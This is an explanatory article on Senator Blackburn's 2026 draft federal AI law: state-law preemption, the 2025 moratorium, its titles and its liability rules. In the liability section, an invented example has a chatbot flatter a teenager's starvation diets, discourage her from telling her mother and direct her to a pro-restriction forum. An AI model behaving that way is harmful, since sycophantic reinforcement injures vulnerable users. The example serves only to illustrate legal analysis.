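# The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act: Senator Blackburn's Draft Law and the Groups Behind It

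## The fight over state AI laws before the draft

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States law on artificial intelligence by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. She released its text, 291 pages in 17 titles, on 18 March 2026, after publishing a shorter outline the previous December. Its subjects include children's use of chatbots, copyright, lawsuits over harm, tests of the most powerful AI models and the electricity costs of data centers. Blackburn called for "one federal rulebook for AI" in a statement that Axios quoted in *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*. On 22 April 2026 she announced support from conservative, creator, child-safety and AI-safety groups.

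The Act came out of a dispute over whether Congress or the states should write the rules for AI. In the summer of 2025, Blackburn helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws for ten years. Less than nine months later, she proposed her own federal law as a solution to the patchwork of state laws.

Blackburn served four years in the Tennessee Senate, 16 in the US House and then nearly eight in the US Senate, according to the Associated Press report *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). She won the governorship in November 2026 and must resign her Senate seat to take office. Her work on technology has centered on two bills, both of which she later folded into the March draft. The Kids Online Safety Act, which she sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, addresses harm to minors on online platforms. The NO FAKES Act, which she co-sponsored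 with the Democrat Chris Coons, addresses computer-generated imitations of a person's voice or likeness, a current concern in Tennessee, which has a large music industry.

### Drafts, bills and the 60-vote Senate

The March draft is a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before formally introducing it. It has no bill number and no legal force. Once a senator introduces a bill, it gets a number and normally goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thought it unclear whether Blackburn's text would enter that process or instead go through informal talks with agencies, companies and other senators whose support she would need.

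An introduced bill then faces the filibuster, the practice of holding up a Senate vote by prolonging debate. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. In September 2026, the House passed a modest bill on data centers and energy costs by 417 to 3. It then failed in the Senate, 57 to 43, where Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes, as the Salina Post reported in *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

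One large exception is budget bills passed under a procedure called reconciliation, which need only a simple majority. That makes them tempting to legislators who want to pass policies that could never get 60 votes.

### Preemption and the other legal terms

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes two ways this can happen.

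Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Preemption can also be implied, and the most important kind for AI is conflict preemption. If a federal law required a warning label and a state law prohibited it, a manufacturer could not obey both, and the state law would give way. Courts also find a conflict where a state law is merely an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve, a test that is much looser and harder to predict. The Supreme Court has at times started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but it has applied the presumption inconsistently.

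A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may set a higher one. Federal meat-inspection law sets a ceiling on labeling rules, because states may not require labels that add to the federal ones or differ from them. A strict state AI law would stay in force under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling, so the effect of promised national AI standards on such laws depends on which kind they are.

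A savings clause states which other laws a statute leaves in force. The federal car-safety statute has one, so a carmaker that meets federal standards can still face ordinary injury lawsuits under state law. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal safety rules impliedly blocked some of those lawsuits, even though nothing in the statute expressly did.

Blackburn's text also refers repeatedly to a duty of care and to Section 230. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to others. For example, a grocer who leaves a spill on the floor may have to pay a customer who slips on it. Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a diner posts a false and damaging review, the restaurant can sue the diner but generally not the website.

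### The state laws at stake

Congress had passed no general AI statute, and the states did not wait for one. In 2025 all 50 introduced AI legislation and 38 adopted some, by the count in Ropes & Gray (2026). Much of it was narrow. Three laws give an idea of the range:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, of March 2024, protects performers against AI impersonation of their voice and likeness.
- Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, also of 2024, aimed to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful bias in decisions that AI systems make or influence.
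- California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, requires developers of large advanced models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack.

The companies objected to the number of different state rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, according to PBS. State officials and safety advocates answered that, with no federal law in place, suspending state laws would leave the industry answerable to almost nobody. The dispute has lasted partly because both points can be true.

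### The moratorium and its defeat

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The package was moving through reconciliation, which let it avoid a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about non-budget policy out of such bills, and a flat ban on state laws is hard to justify as a budget matter. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from BEAD, a federal broadband program, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

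Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version would have cut states that regulated AI off only from a new $500 million fund, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that it put all $42 billion of the broadband program at risk. On her reading, the condition came close to a ban, since few states could afford to give up their share.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted Cruz's approach, but the moratorium faced broad political opposition. According to Cantwell's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Blackburn also opposed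 it, and on 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states for a public discussion of what the moratorium would do to consumers.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and to exempt state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice and likeness. In a statement that PYMNTS carried, Blackburn said she was pleased that the new text would spare laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." The R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed the agreement in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

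The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics objected at once, and Axios (2025) reported their complaint that states would have to prove their laws passed this test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act could fail it. The Senate Commerce Committee collected such reactions in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The argument was awkward for Blackburn, who had negotiated the exemption with laws like Tennessee's in mind. It was plausible, though, because almost any law about AI burdens AI systems somehow, and a company could have spent years litigating whether a burden was undue. News From The States pointed out that laws on AI models and automated decisions had no exemption at all.

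The deal lasted about a day. On Monday night Blackburn said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection, and she joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The copy of the amendment posted by Blackburn's office has one operative line, which strikes section 40012.

The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama," an all-night series of votes on amendments. Voting on Blackburn's amendment opened at 4:09 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July 2025, and the result came at 4:24. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). The *Daily Digest* of the Congressional Record (2025) gives the same count for the vote, number 363 on amendment 2814, but lists it under 30 June because the Senate had not adjourned overnight, so accounts differ on the date. The compromise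 text, which Cruz had offered on Blackburn's behalf, never came to a vote. The Senate passed the rest of the package 51 to 50 around noon, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

The 99 to 1 vote does not show that the Senate opposed preemption itself. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had championed, as MeriTalk reported, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. Blackburn's objection was conditional. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from her office, she argued that Congress could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She opposed removing state protections without replacing them, but she did not object to federal law overriding state law once Congress had supplied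 protections she thought adequate. The March draft follows from that position.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, and Congress again left it out. A draft executive order on the subject leaked on 20 November and then seemed to stall, as DLA Piper recounted in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December. The Federal Register text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard and assigns the following work:

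| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy | 30 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and those to refer to the task force | 90 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Deny states with such laws the part of their broadband money not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
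| All agencies | Assess whether they can make discretionary grants depend on a state not enacting, or not enforcing, conflicting AI laws | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on when federal consumer law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 90 days |

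The FTC task depends on a theory of conflict preemption. The argument is that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company would break federal law by obeying a state law that forces its model to replace a truthful answer with another one. Trump's order applies this reasoning to Colorado's law, which it contends "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order cites no court ruling to support this reading.

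Trump also asked his AI adviser and his science adviser to recommend legislation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exemptions also included "other topics" to be determined. The White House published its framework in March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft.

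These exemptions apply only to what the advisers could recommend to Congress, and the sections on lawsuits and funding contain no matching list. The exemptions also do not mention voice and likeness, the subject of the ELVIS Act, or catastrophic risk, the subject of California's law. Laws of both kinds could be exempted only as "other topics."

### What the order could not do

An executive order instructs the executive branch and cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority that Congress has given them. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, the law firm Gibson Dunn judged the agencies unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and advised businesses to keep complying with state AI laws. According to *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation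 of AI*, in IA Magazine, a statute like the failed moratorium would have made preemption possible, whereas the order gave the Justice Department no new powers and made no state law easier to challenge.

That left the courts, where the administration's main constitutional argument is that some state AI laws improperly regulate interstate commerce. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, suggested that federal power over such commerce could override them. John Bergmayer, of the nonprofit Public Knowledge, replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time," according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Precedent favors Bergmayer, at least on the broad version of the claim. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs whose pork is sold there, even though most of that pork comes from other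 states. A particular AI law might still improperly regulate interstate commerce, but the Justice Department would have to show this for each law separately.

Even where the law did not stop states, the threat of losing money could have made legislators cautious, but there was little sign of this in the first six months. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld funds, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

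## From the December 2025 outline to the March 2026 text

Blackburn published the first version of her plan on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the executive order. This version, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, was a five-page summary of 26 sections, some only a sentence long, and not yet a draft law. The accompanying press release, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presented the Act as a way to "codify" Trump's order and carried endorsements from two of his allies, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis and the broadcaster Steve Bannon.

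"TRUMP AMERICA AI" is an acronym for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ..."

The December outline had 26 sections. Twenty-one proposed policies, and the other five covered general matters such as definitions and preemption. Thirteen of the 21 policy sections reappear in some form in the March draft, and eight do not. Three of the March draft's titles have no counterpart in the outline.

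### Provisions that disappeared

The December outline had a section on catastrophic risk. It would have required large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to write and follow protocols for managing that risk, publish transparency reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would have set up a way for the companies and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. The section would also have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 is such a law, so the December version would probably have replaced it with similar federal duties.

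Blackburn dropped both the duties and the preemption. She kept a separate December proposal, now Title VI, for federal testing of the most powerful systems, but it does not require companies to publish anything about their models. She also dropped annual progress reports from companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). Under Title VI, the Energy Department, rather than the companies, would advise Congress on whether AI might surpass human control.

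Three other deletions had less to do with AI safety:

- **Chips.** Companies would have had to offer advanced AI chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern."
- **Very large platforms.** Platforms whose US users equal at least 34% of the population, or roughly 115 million people, would have had to make their services work with others. They could not have steered users to their own products or used data from business customers to compete with them.
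- **Land and housing.** Two sections would have opened cleaned-up toxic waste sites and federal land to housing, data centers and power plants, and created a fund to build homes for veterans and middle-class workers.

The March 2026 text omits two of the outline's proposals for creators. One would have let copyright owners license their works to AI companies as a group. Competitors who set prices together normally risk breaking antitrust law, so the outline included a limited exemption for these owners, with arbitration to settle the rates. The White House framework later asked Congress to consider something similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

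The other was a federal right to sue any company that trained AI on a person's data without explicit consent. It covered copyrighted works and personal information such as browsing history, location and biometrics. Courts could have awarded punitive damages, and companies could not have used contract terms to force these claims into arbitration. The March draft instead declares that unauthorized training is not fair use, which would strengthen a copyright owner's ordinary infringement suit. It also lets owners sue over the removal or alteration of provenance data, which is attached to a work to show where it came from. People whose personal data went into a model get no comparable right.

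### Provisions that changed or arrived

Section 230 changed the most. In December Blackburn proposed a "Bad Samaritan" exception, which would have removed immunity from platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit content violating federal criminal law. The outline would also have required online services to tell users about parental controls. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), a law firm's reading of the outline, warned that even this would make lawsuits harder to dismiss early, because platforms would have to litigate what counts as facilitating. The March draft would repeal Section 230 entirely, two years after the bill's enactment.

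The March text narrowed the bias audits. The December outline called for audits of high-risk AI systems to look for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation." Protected characteristics in American law typically include race and sex, so an audit of a hiring system would have checked whether it marked down women. The March text requires auditors to look only for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. A hiring system that marked down women would still pass if it treated Republicans and Democrats alike, although existing discrimination law would still apply to the employer.

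Blackburn rewrote two other proposals. The planned Federal AI Safety Institute became the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, which would develop voluntary practices and have no new enforcement power. The December outline would have made data center operators pay the full cost of the energy and water infrastructure they need. The March text replaced this with agreements between operators and the Secretary of Energy, which cover electricity costs but not water. Operators who refuse to sign could lose federal incentives.

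The three new titles would let copyright owners subpoena records about AI training, would set standards for labeling AI-generated content, and would write into law Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

Blackburn's office gave no reasons for these changes in its March press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Axios reported none. In a column dated 27 April, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn wrote that the bill would create a federal right to sue over AI training without consent, require audits for bias on protected characteristics, and make data centers pay for water infrastructure. All three provisions match the December outline, but none appears in that form in the March text.

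### The White House's reported part

On the day she released the draft, Blackburn told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this as just a guideline" for discussion, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Asked about the proposal, a White House spokesperson spoke only of "productive conversations with legislators." A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Blackburn had been working with the White House on the draft and expected the negotiation to continue, and that her office had shared a copy with Cruz before the release.

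In April, Blackburn went further, telling the conservative Daily Signal that she had talked directly with Trump while preparing to draft the bill and had included people in the White House in the work (Mitchell, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, 2026). She was responding to Nathan Leamer, an advocate for AI innovation, who had dismissed her bill as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House's plan.

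The claim that Trump asked for the draft therefore rests on Blackburn's word, and the claim that his staff helped rests on her word and that of one unnamed source. Two of the March provisions would put White House policies into law: the "woke AI" order and Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on data center electricity costs. But the fair use provision contradicts the administration's stated view that training on copyrighted works is legal. PYMNTS noted differences between Blackburn's draft and a "purported White House version," and described her as trying hard to avoid an open clash. The evidence is consistent with Blackburn consulting the White House and then writing her own bill.

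### The 17 titles and where they came from

Roll Call traced nine of that bill's 17 titles to earlier Senate legislation. Roll Call, Axios and Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* named the sponsors listed below, but some of the bills have others.

| Title | What it would do | Earlier bill or other source | Named sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | — | — |
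| II | Require public companies and federal agencies to report AI-related hiring and layoffs every quarter | Job-reporting bill, November 2025 | Hawley (R) |
| III | Repeal Section 230 after two years | Sunset Section 230 Act | Graham (R) |
| IV | Require online platforms to protect users under 17 | Kids Online Safety Act, May 2025 | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| V | Ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify ages | GUARD Act, October 2025 | Hawley (R) |
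| VI | Make developers of the most powerful systems join a federal testing program before release | AI risk evaluation bill | Hawley (R) |
| VII | Let individuals and governments sue over harm from AI products | AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) |
| VIII | Require yearly audits of high-risk systems for political bias | — | — |
| IX | Give the federal AI standards center a basis in statute and support test facilities and research prizes | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | — |
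| X | Create a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers | — | — |
| XI | Have data center operators agree to cover their electricity costs | Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge | — |
| XII | Give people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | NO FAKES Act, April 2025 | Coons (D), Blackburn (R) |
| XIII | Let copyright owners subpoena records of AI training | TRAIN Act, July 2025 | Welch (D) |
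| XIV | Set standards for tracing and labeling AI-generated content | Content provenance bill | Cantwell (D) |
| XV | Declare that unauthorized AI training on copyrighted works is not fair use | — | — |
| XVI | Limit federal agencies to language models that meet "unbiased" principles | Trump's executive order of July 2025 | — |
| XVII | Set general rules on preemption, severability and the effective date | — | — |

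Democrats were the lead sponsors of four of the nine earlier bills: Richard Durbin of Illinois, Chris Coons of Delaware, Peter Welch of Vermont and Maria Cantwell of Washington. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led three, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, led one. Blackburn led only the Kids Online Safety Act. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, found that Blackburn's draft included the GUARD, TRAIN and NO FAKES Acts nearly word for word.

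The proposals with no named source are fewer and mostly short. Titles I and VIII take up about ten of the 291 pages. Title I's central test comes from the Kids Online Safety Act. In both bills, the test is whether "a reasonable and prudent person would agree" that the harm was foreseeable and that the product's design contributed to it. The older bill applies the test to platforms used by minors and lists the harms, while Title I applies it to chatbots, protects users of any age and has no list. Title XV is also short, but its rule on fair use could affect almost every company that trains a large model.

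Borrowing from existing bills gave Blackburn some support from the start. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 to 3 in July 2024. Duball suggested that Democrats who opposed the new package would have to explain why they were giving up a chance to enact the Kids Online Safety Act. But a senator who likes one title can vote for the original bill instead. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Mitchell that the Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest. Blackburn named those two as her red lines and accepted that the bill would need "additions and subtractions" elsewhere.

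The draft's breadth also created procedural problems and drew criticism. Roll Call noted that several committees could claim jurisdiction over it, and that committees had not yet begun amending and voting on most of its component bills. Calli Schroder, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Duball that by covering so much at once the draft "fails to meaningfully address AI's problems."

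### The "4 Cs"

Blackburn presents this mixture under four headings, the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Axios pointed out a similar set in Trump's December order, which mentions children, censorship, copyrights and communities. Blackburn's list has creators instead of copyrights and conservatives instead of censorship, so all four of her headings name groups of people.

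Her office has moved provisions around under these headings. The December release left out product liability and federal testing of advanced AI, although the outline contained them. The March release put product liability (Title VII) under children and the testing program (Title VI) under communities, next to job reports and data center costs. Neither heading fits very well, because Title VII lets adults and businesses sue over property damage and financial loss, and Title VI addresses loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon by foreign adversaries.

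The heading for conservatives covers the bias audits and the "woke AI" rule. Blackburn's office justifies the audits by citing what it calls a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures." The March draft places the audits in a title called "Bias Mitigation and Equity" and does not single out conservatives. An auditor would also have to report discrimination against liberals.

In March, Blackburn's office added a fifth heading, "Empowering AI Innovation," for the titles on the standards center and the shared research resource. The two titles run from page 131 to 217, nearly a third of the draft.

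## The duty of care, product liability and the repeal of Section 230

Titles I, III and VII of the March draft address who is liable when an AI system hurts someone. Title I would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care and would leave enforcement to government lawyers. Title VII would let injured people sue over AI systems much as they can over other defective products. Title III would repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online services.

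An invented case illustrates the differences. Emma is 16 and uses a homework app whose maker licenses its chatbot from a large AI company. She asks the chatbot about dieting, and over five months it praises each smaller meal plan she proposes. When she wonders about telling her mother, it replies that her mother would only worry. It also sends her to an online forum whose members encourage each other to eat less. Emma is hospitalized with an eating disorder, and her parents want to know whom they can hold responsible.

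### Title I: a duty of care for chatbot developers

Title I runs about six pages in the text Senator Blackburn's office released. It would require each developer of an AI chatbot to "exercise reasonable care" in designing, developing and operating the chatbot, to prevent and mitigate harm to its users. As in the Kids Online Safety Act, the harm must be foreseeable, and the way the developer built and ran the chatbot must have contributed to it.

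Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It requires a developer to take the precautions a sensible developer would take, given how likely and serious the harm is and what it would cost to reduce the risk. A developer can meet this standard even if a user is hurt. If the AI company had tested its chatbot on conversations like Emma's, trained it to recognize signs of an eating disorder and watched for failures, it might have met the standard even though the precautions failed in her case.

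To show that the harm was foreseeable, a government lawyer would not have to prove that the company expected Emma's illness in particular. Eating disorders among teenagers are a familiar problem, and lawsuits since 2025 have alleged that chatbots reinforce users' dangerous beliefs. A company would now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm.

Contribution is fairly easy to show. The chatbot would only have to be one factor among several, even if Emma worried about her weight before she opened the app. Title VII is stricter and requires a "proximate cause," a link between the conduct and the harm that is close enough for the law to hold someone responsible.

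The FTC would have to write rules setting minimum safeguards. Title I gives no examples of these safeguards and sets no deadline for the rules, but the duty of care would begin 180 days after enactment. Federal rules often take longer than that, so developers might well have only the general standard to guide them at first. The December outline from Senator Blackburn's office would also have required regular risk assessments. The March text does not require them, although the FTC could perhaps do so by rule.

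The FTC would treat a violation of Title I like a violation of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It could therefore seek fines from a company that knowingly violated the title, which it generally cannot do for a first unfair practice. State attorneys general could also sue to stop the conduct or to win compensation for their residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the FTC could then join the case and move it to federal court. While an FTC suit was pending, no state could sue the same defendant over the same violation.

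Private individuals such as Emma's parents could not sue under Title I. Her parents could complain to the FTC or to their state's attorney general, and if the state won compensation, some of it might eventually reach them.

### Who counts as a developer or a "covered platform"

Senator Blackburn's office described Title I as a duty on "AI developers" in both the March press release and the official summary, but the bill text covers only chatbot developers, as Roll Call and Latham & Watkins reported. A company whose software reads X-rays or ranks job applicants would have no duty under Title I, even if the harm was foreseeable.

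For the largest AI companies the difference is smaller, because the draft defines a chatbot broadly. The definition covers any online service or application that accepts open-ended input, in ordinary language or in several media, and produces responses that its developer has not fully determined in advance. Many image generators and coding assistants would probably qualify. The draft exempts tools, such as an airline's booking assistant, that give only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. A homework app that could only do algebra might also be exempt, but Emma's could also discuss her diet, so the exemption probably would not cover it.

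Title I does not define "developer." The draft's general definitions omit the word, and Title VII's definition applies only to that title. In Emma's case, the AI company trained the model, while the app's maker may have chosen the chatbot's personality and written its standing instructions. Either could say that the other developed the chatbot. A court might decide that both did, but a company deciding today whether to build such an app could not be sure of the outcome.

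A more serious slip is in the clause on state enforcement, which lets an attorney general sue when a "covered platform" has violated Title I. That term comes from Title IV, on children's online safety, where its definition applies to only one part of the title. Using the same definition in Title I would not help much. It covers online platforms, video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use, but an "online platform" there is one that mainly offers a forum for users' own content, whereas a chatbot mainly produces content itself.

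A chatbot company facing a state lawsuit would surely raise this. The court might decide that Congress plainly meant chatbot developers, since Title I places duties on nobody else, or it might apply the words as written. Blackburn's staff probably carried the phrase over when they adapted enforcement language from the Kids Online Safety Act. Such errors are common in discussion drafts, and changing two words would fix this one. Until someone does, the FTC is the only enforcer whose power under Title I is clear.

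The duty also protects only users. If a chatbot encouraged a user to attack a neighbor, the neighbor's injury would fall outside Title I.

### Title VII: AI as a product

Title VII, the AI LEAD Act, would give Emma's parents the right to sue that Title I withholds. It classifies every AI system as a "covered product," which would settle a dispute now in court between AI companies and their opponents. According to George Mason University's slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), classifying a chatbot as a product makes a well-developed body of liability law apply, and most states allow strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. If a chatbot is a service or a form of expression, the claimant's task is usually harder.

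A claimant could win on any of four grounds, by showing that the necessary facts are more likely than not.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What Emma's parents might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm | The company trained its chatbot to agree with users and never tested how it handled dieting |
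| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm | Nobody told the family that the chatbot's safeguards could weaken in long conversations |
| Broken promise (express warranty) | The product did not match a specific claim the developer made about it, and this caused the harm | The company advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers |
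| Dangerous defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, and the defect caused the harm | A chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating is unreasonably dangerous, however carefully its makers worked |

"Design" in Title VII includes the choice of training data, the training itself, later testing and adjustment, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. The AI company therefore could not defend itself just by showing that no engineer wanted the chatbot to praise starvation diets. This broad meaning suits the technology, because developers shape a large model's behavior through training and often learn what it will do only by trying it.

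To prove negligent design, claimants would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." Emma's parents might point to a competitor whose chatbot stops giving diet advice to minors and suggests talking to a doctor. The AI company might reply that such a chatbot would also turn away teenagers trying to recover. The two sides would argue, mostly through expert witnesses, about whether the alternative would have worked and what users would have lost.

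Claimants can skip this step if the design is "manifestly unreasonable." Lawyers' standard example is a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to injure people, where the sensible choice is not to sell it. A companion chatbot that rewarded teenagers for skipping meals might qualify, but an ordinary chatbot that handled a difficult subject badly probably would not.

Another clause lets a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. This could matter a great deal, because even the developer often cannot trace a particular answer to a cause inside the model. But it is not obvious that an eating disorder "ordinarily" results from a defective chatbot, and the AI company would dispute that it does.

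Under the fourth ground, the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care." The draft is unclear about whether claimants would also need to show an alternative design under this ground. The clause that requires one uses the strict liability ground's phrase "unreasonably dangerous," but it cites the negligent design ground by number. If the requirement applies only to negligence, claimants could often avoid it by suing under strict liability, which would make the fourth ground much more powerful than it first appears.

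Under Title VII, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. If a court treated the FTC's minimum safeguards under Title I as safety regulations, Emma's parents could cite a violation in their own suit, even though Title I gives them no right to sue. Compliance would help the AI company less, because a court could consider it and still find the product defective.

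A developer would be liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or had reason to foresee it from the scientific knowledge of the time. It would not have to warn of open and obvious dangers, but the draft presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18, which would make it hard for the AI company to argue that Emma should have known better.

### Harm, and when deployers pay

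Title VII defines harm to include physical injury, death, damage to property, financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior." An investor could therefore sue the developer of a defective trading assistant that lost her savings, whereas ordinary product liability law does not usually compensate people for purely financial losses.

Including reputation could reopen disputes that AI companies have won. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued for defamation after ChatGPT made up his involvement in a federal lawsuit (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). Under Title VII, someone like Walters could argue that a chatbot that invents facts about people is a defective product. The First Amendment's limits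 on defamation would presumably still apply in some form, since otherwise claimants could avoid them by relabeling their suits.

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for personal or commercial purposes. Read literally, that includes Emma. But deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, and the misuse must be the proximate cause of the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters what the system does or is for. Giving Emma's study assistant a cheerful personality would probably not count, because AI companies license chatbots so that others can build apps on them. Knowingly offering the chatbot to minors when the license forbade it might be misuse.

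If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, Title VII also allows the claimant to collect everything the developer would have owed from the deployer, in this case the app's maker. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but this may be of little use if the developer is bankrupt. A small business that built its product on a free model from a vanished startup could end up paying for the startup's mistakes. Foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive lawsuits before offering their systems in the country, which would only partly solve the problem. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer who had neither modified nor misused the system.

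The draft is unclear about how much each party owes when both are at fault. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the result as joint and several liability, which normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either party. The draft uses that phrase but limits liability to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct," and a person who owes only a portion is not normally liable for the rest.

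### Bringing a Title VII suit

Title VII would prevent companies from avoiding these rules by contract. Terms of service could not waive a user's rights under Title VII or applicable state law, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The same limits would apply to a developer's contracts with deployers. Many online services require users to take disputes to private arbitration, but such clauses would probably be unenforceable under Title VII because they keep users out of court.

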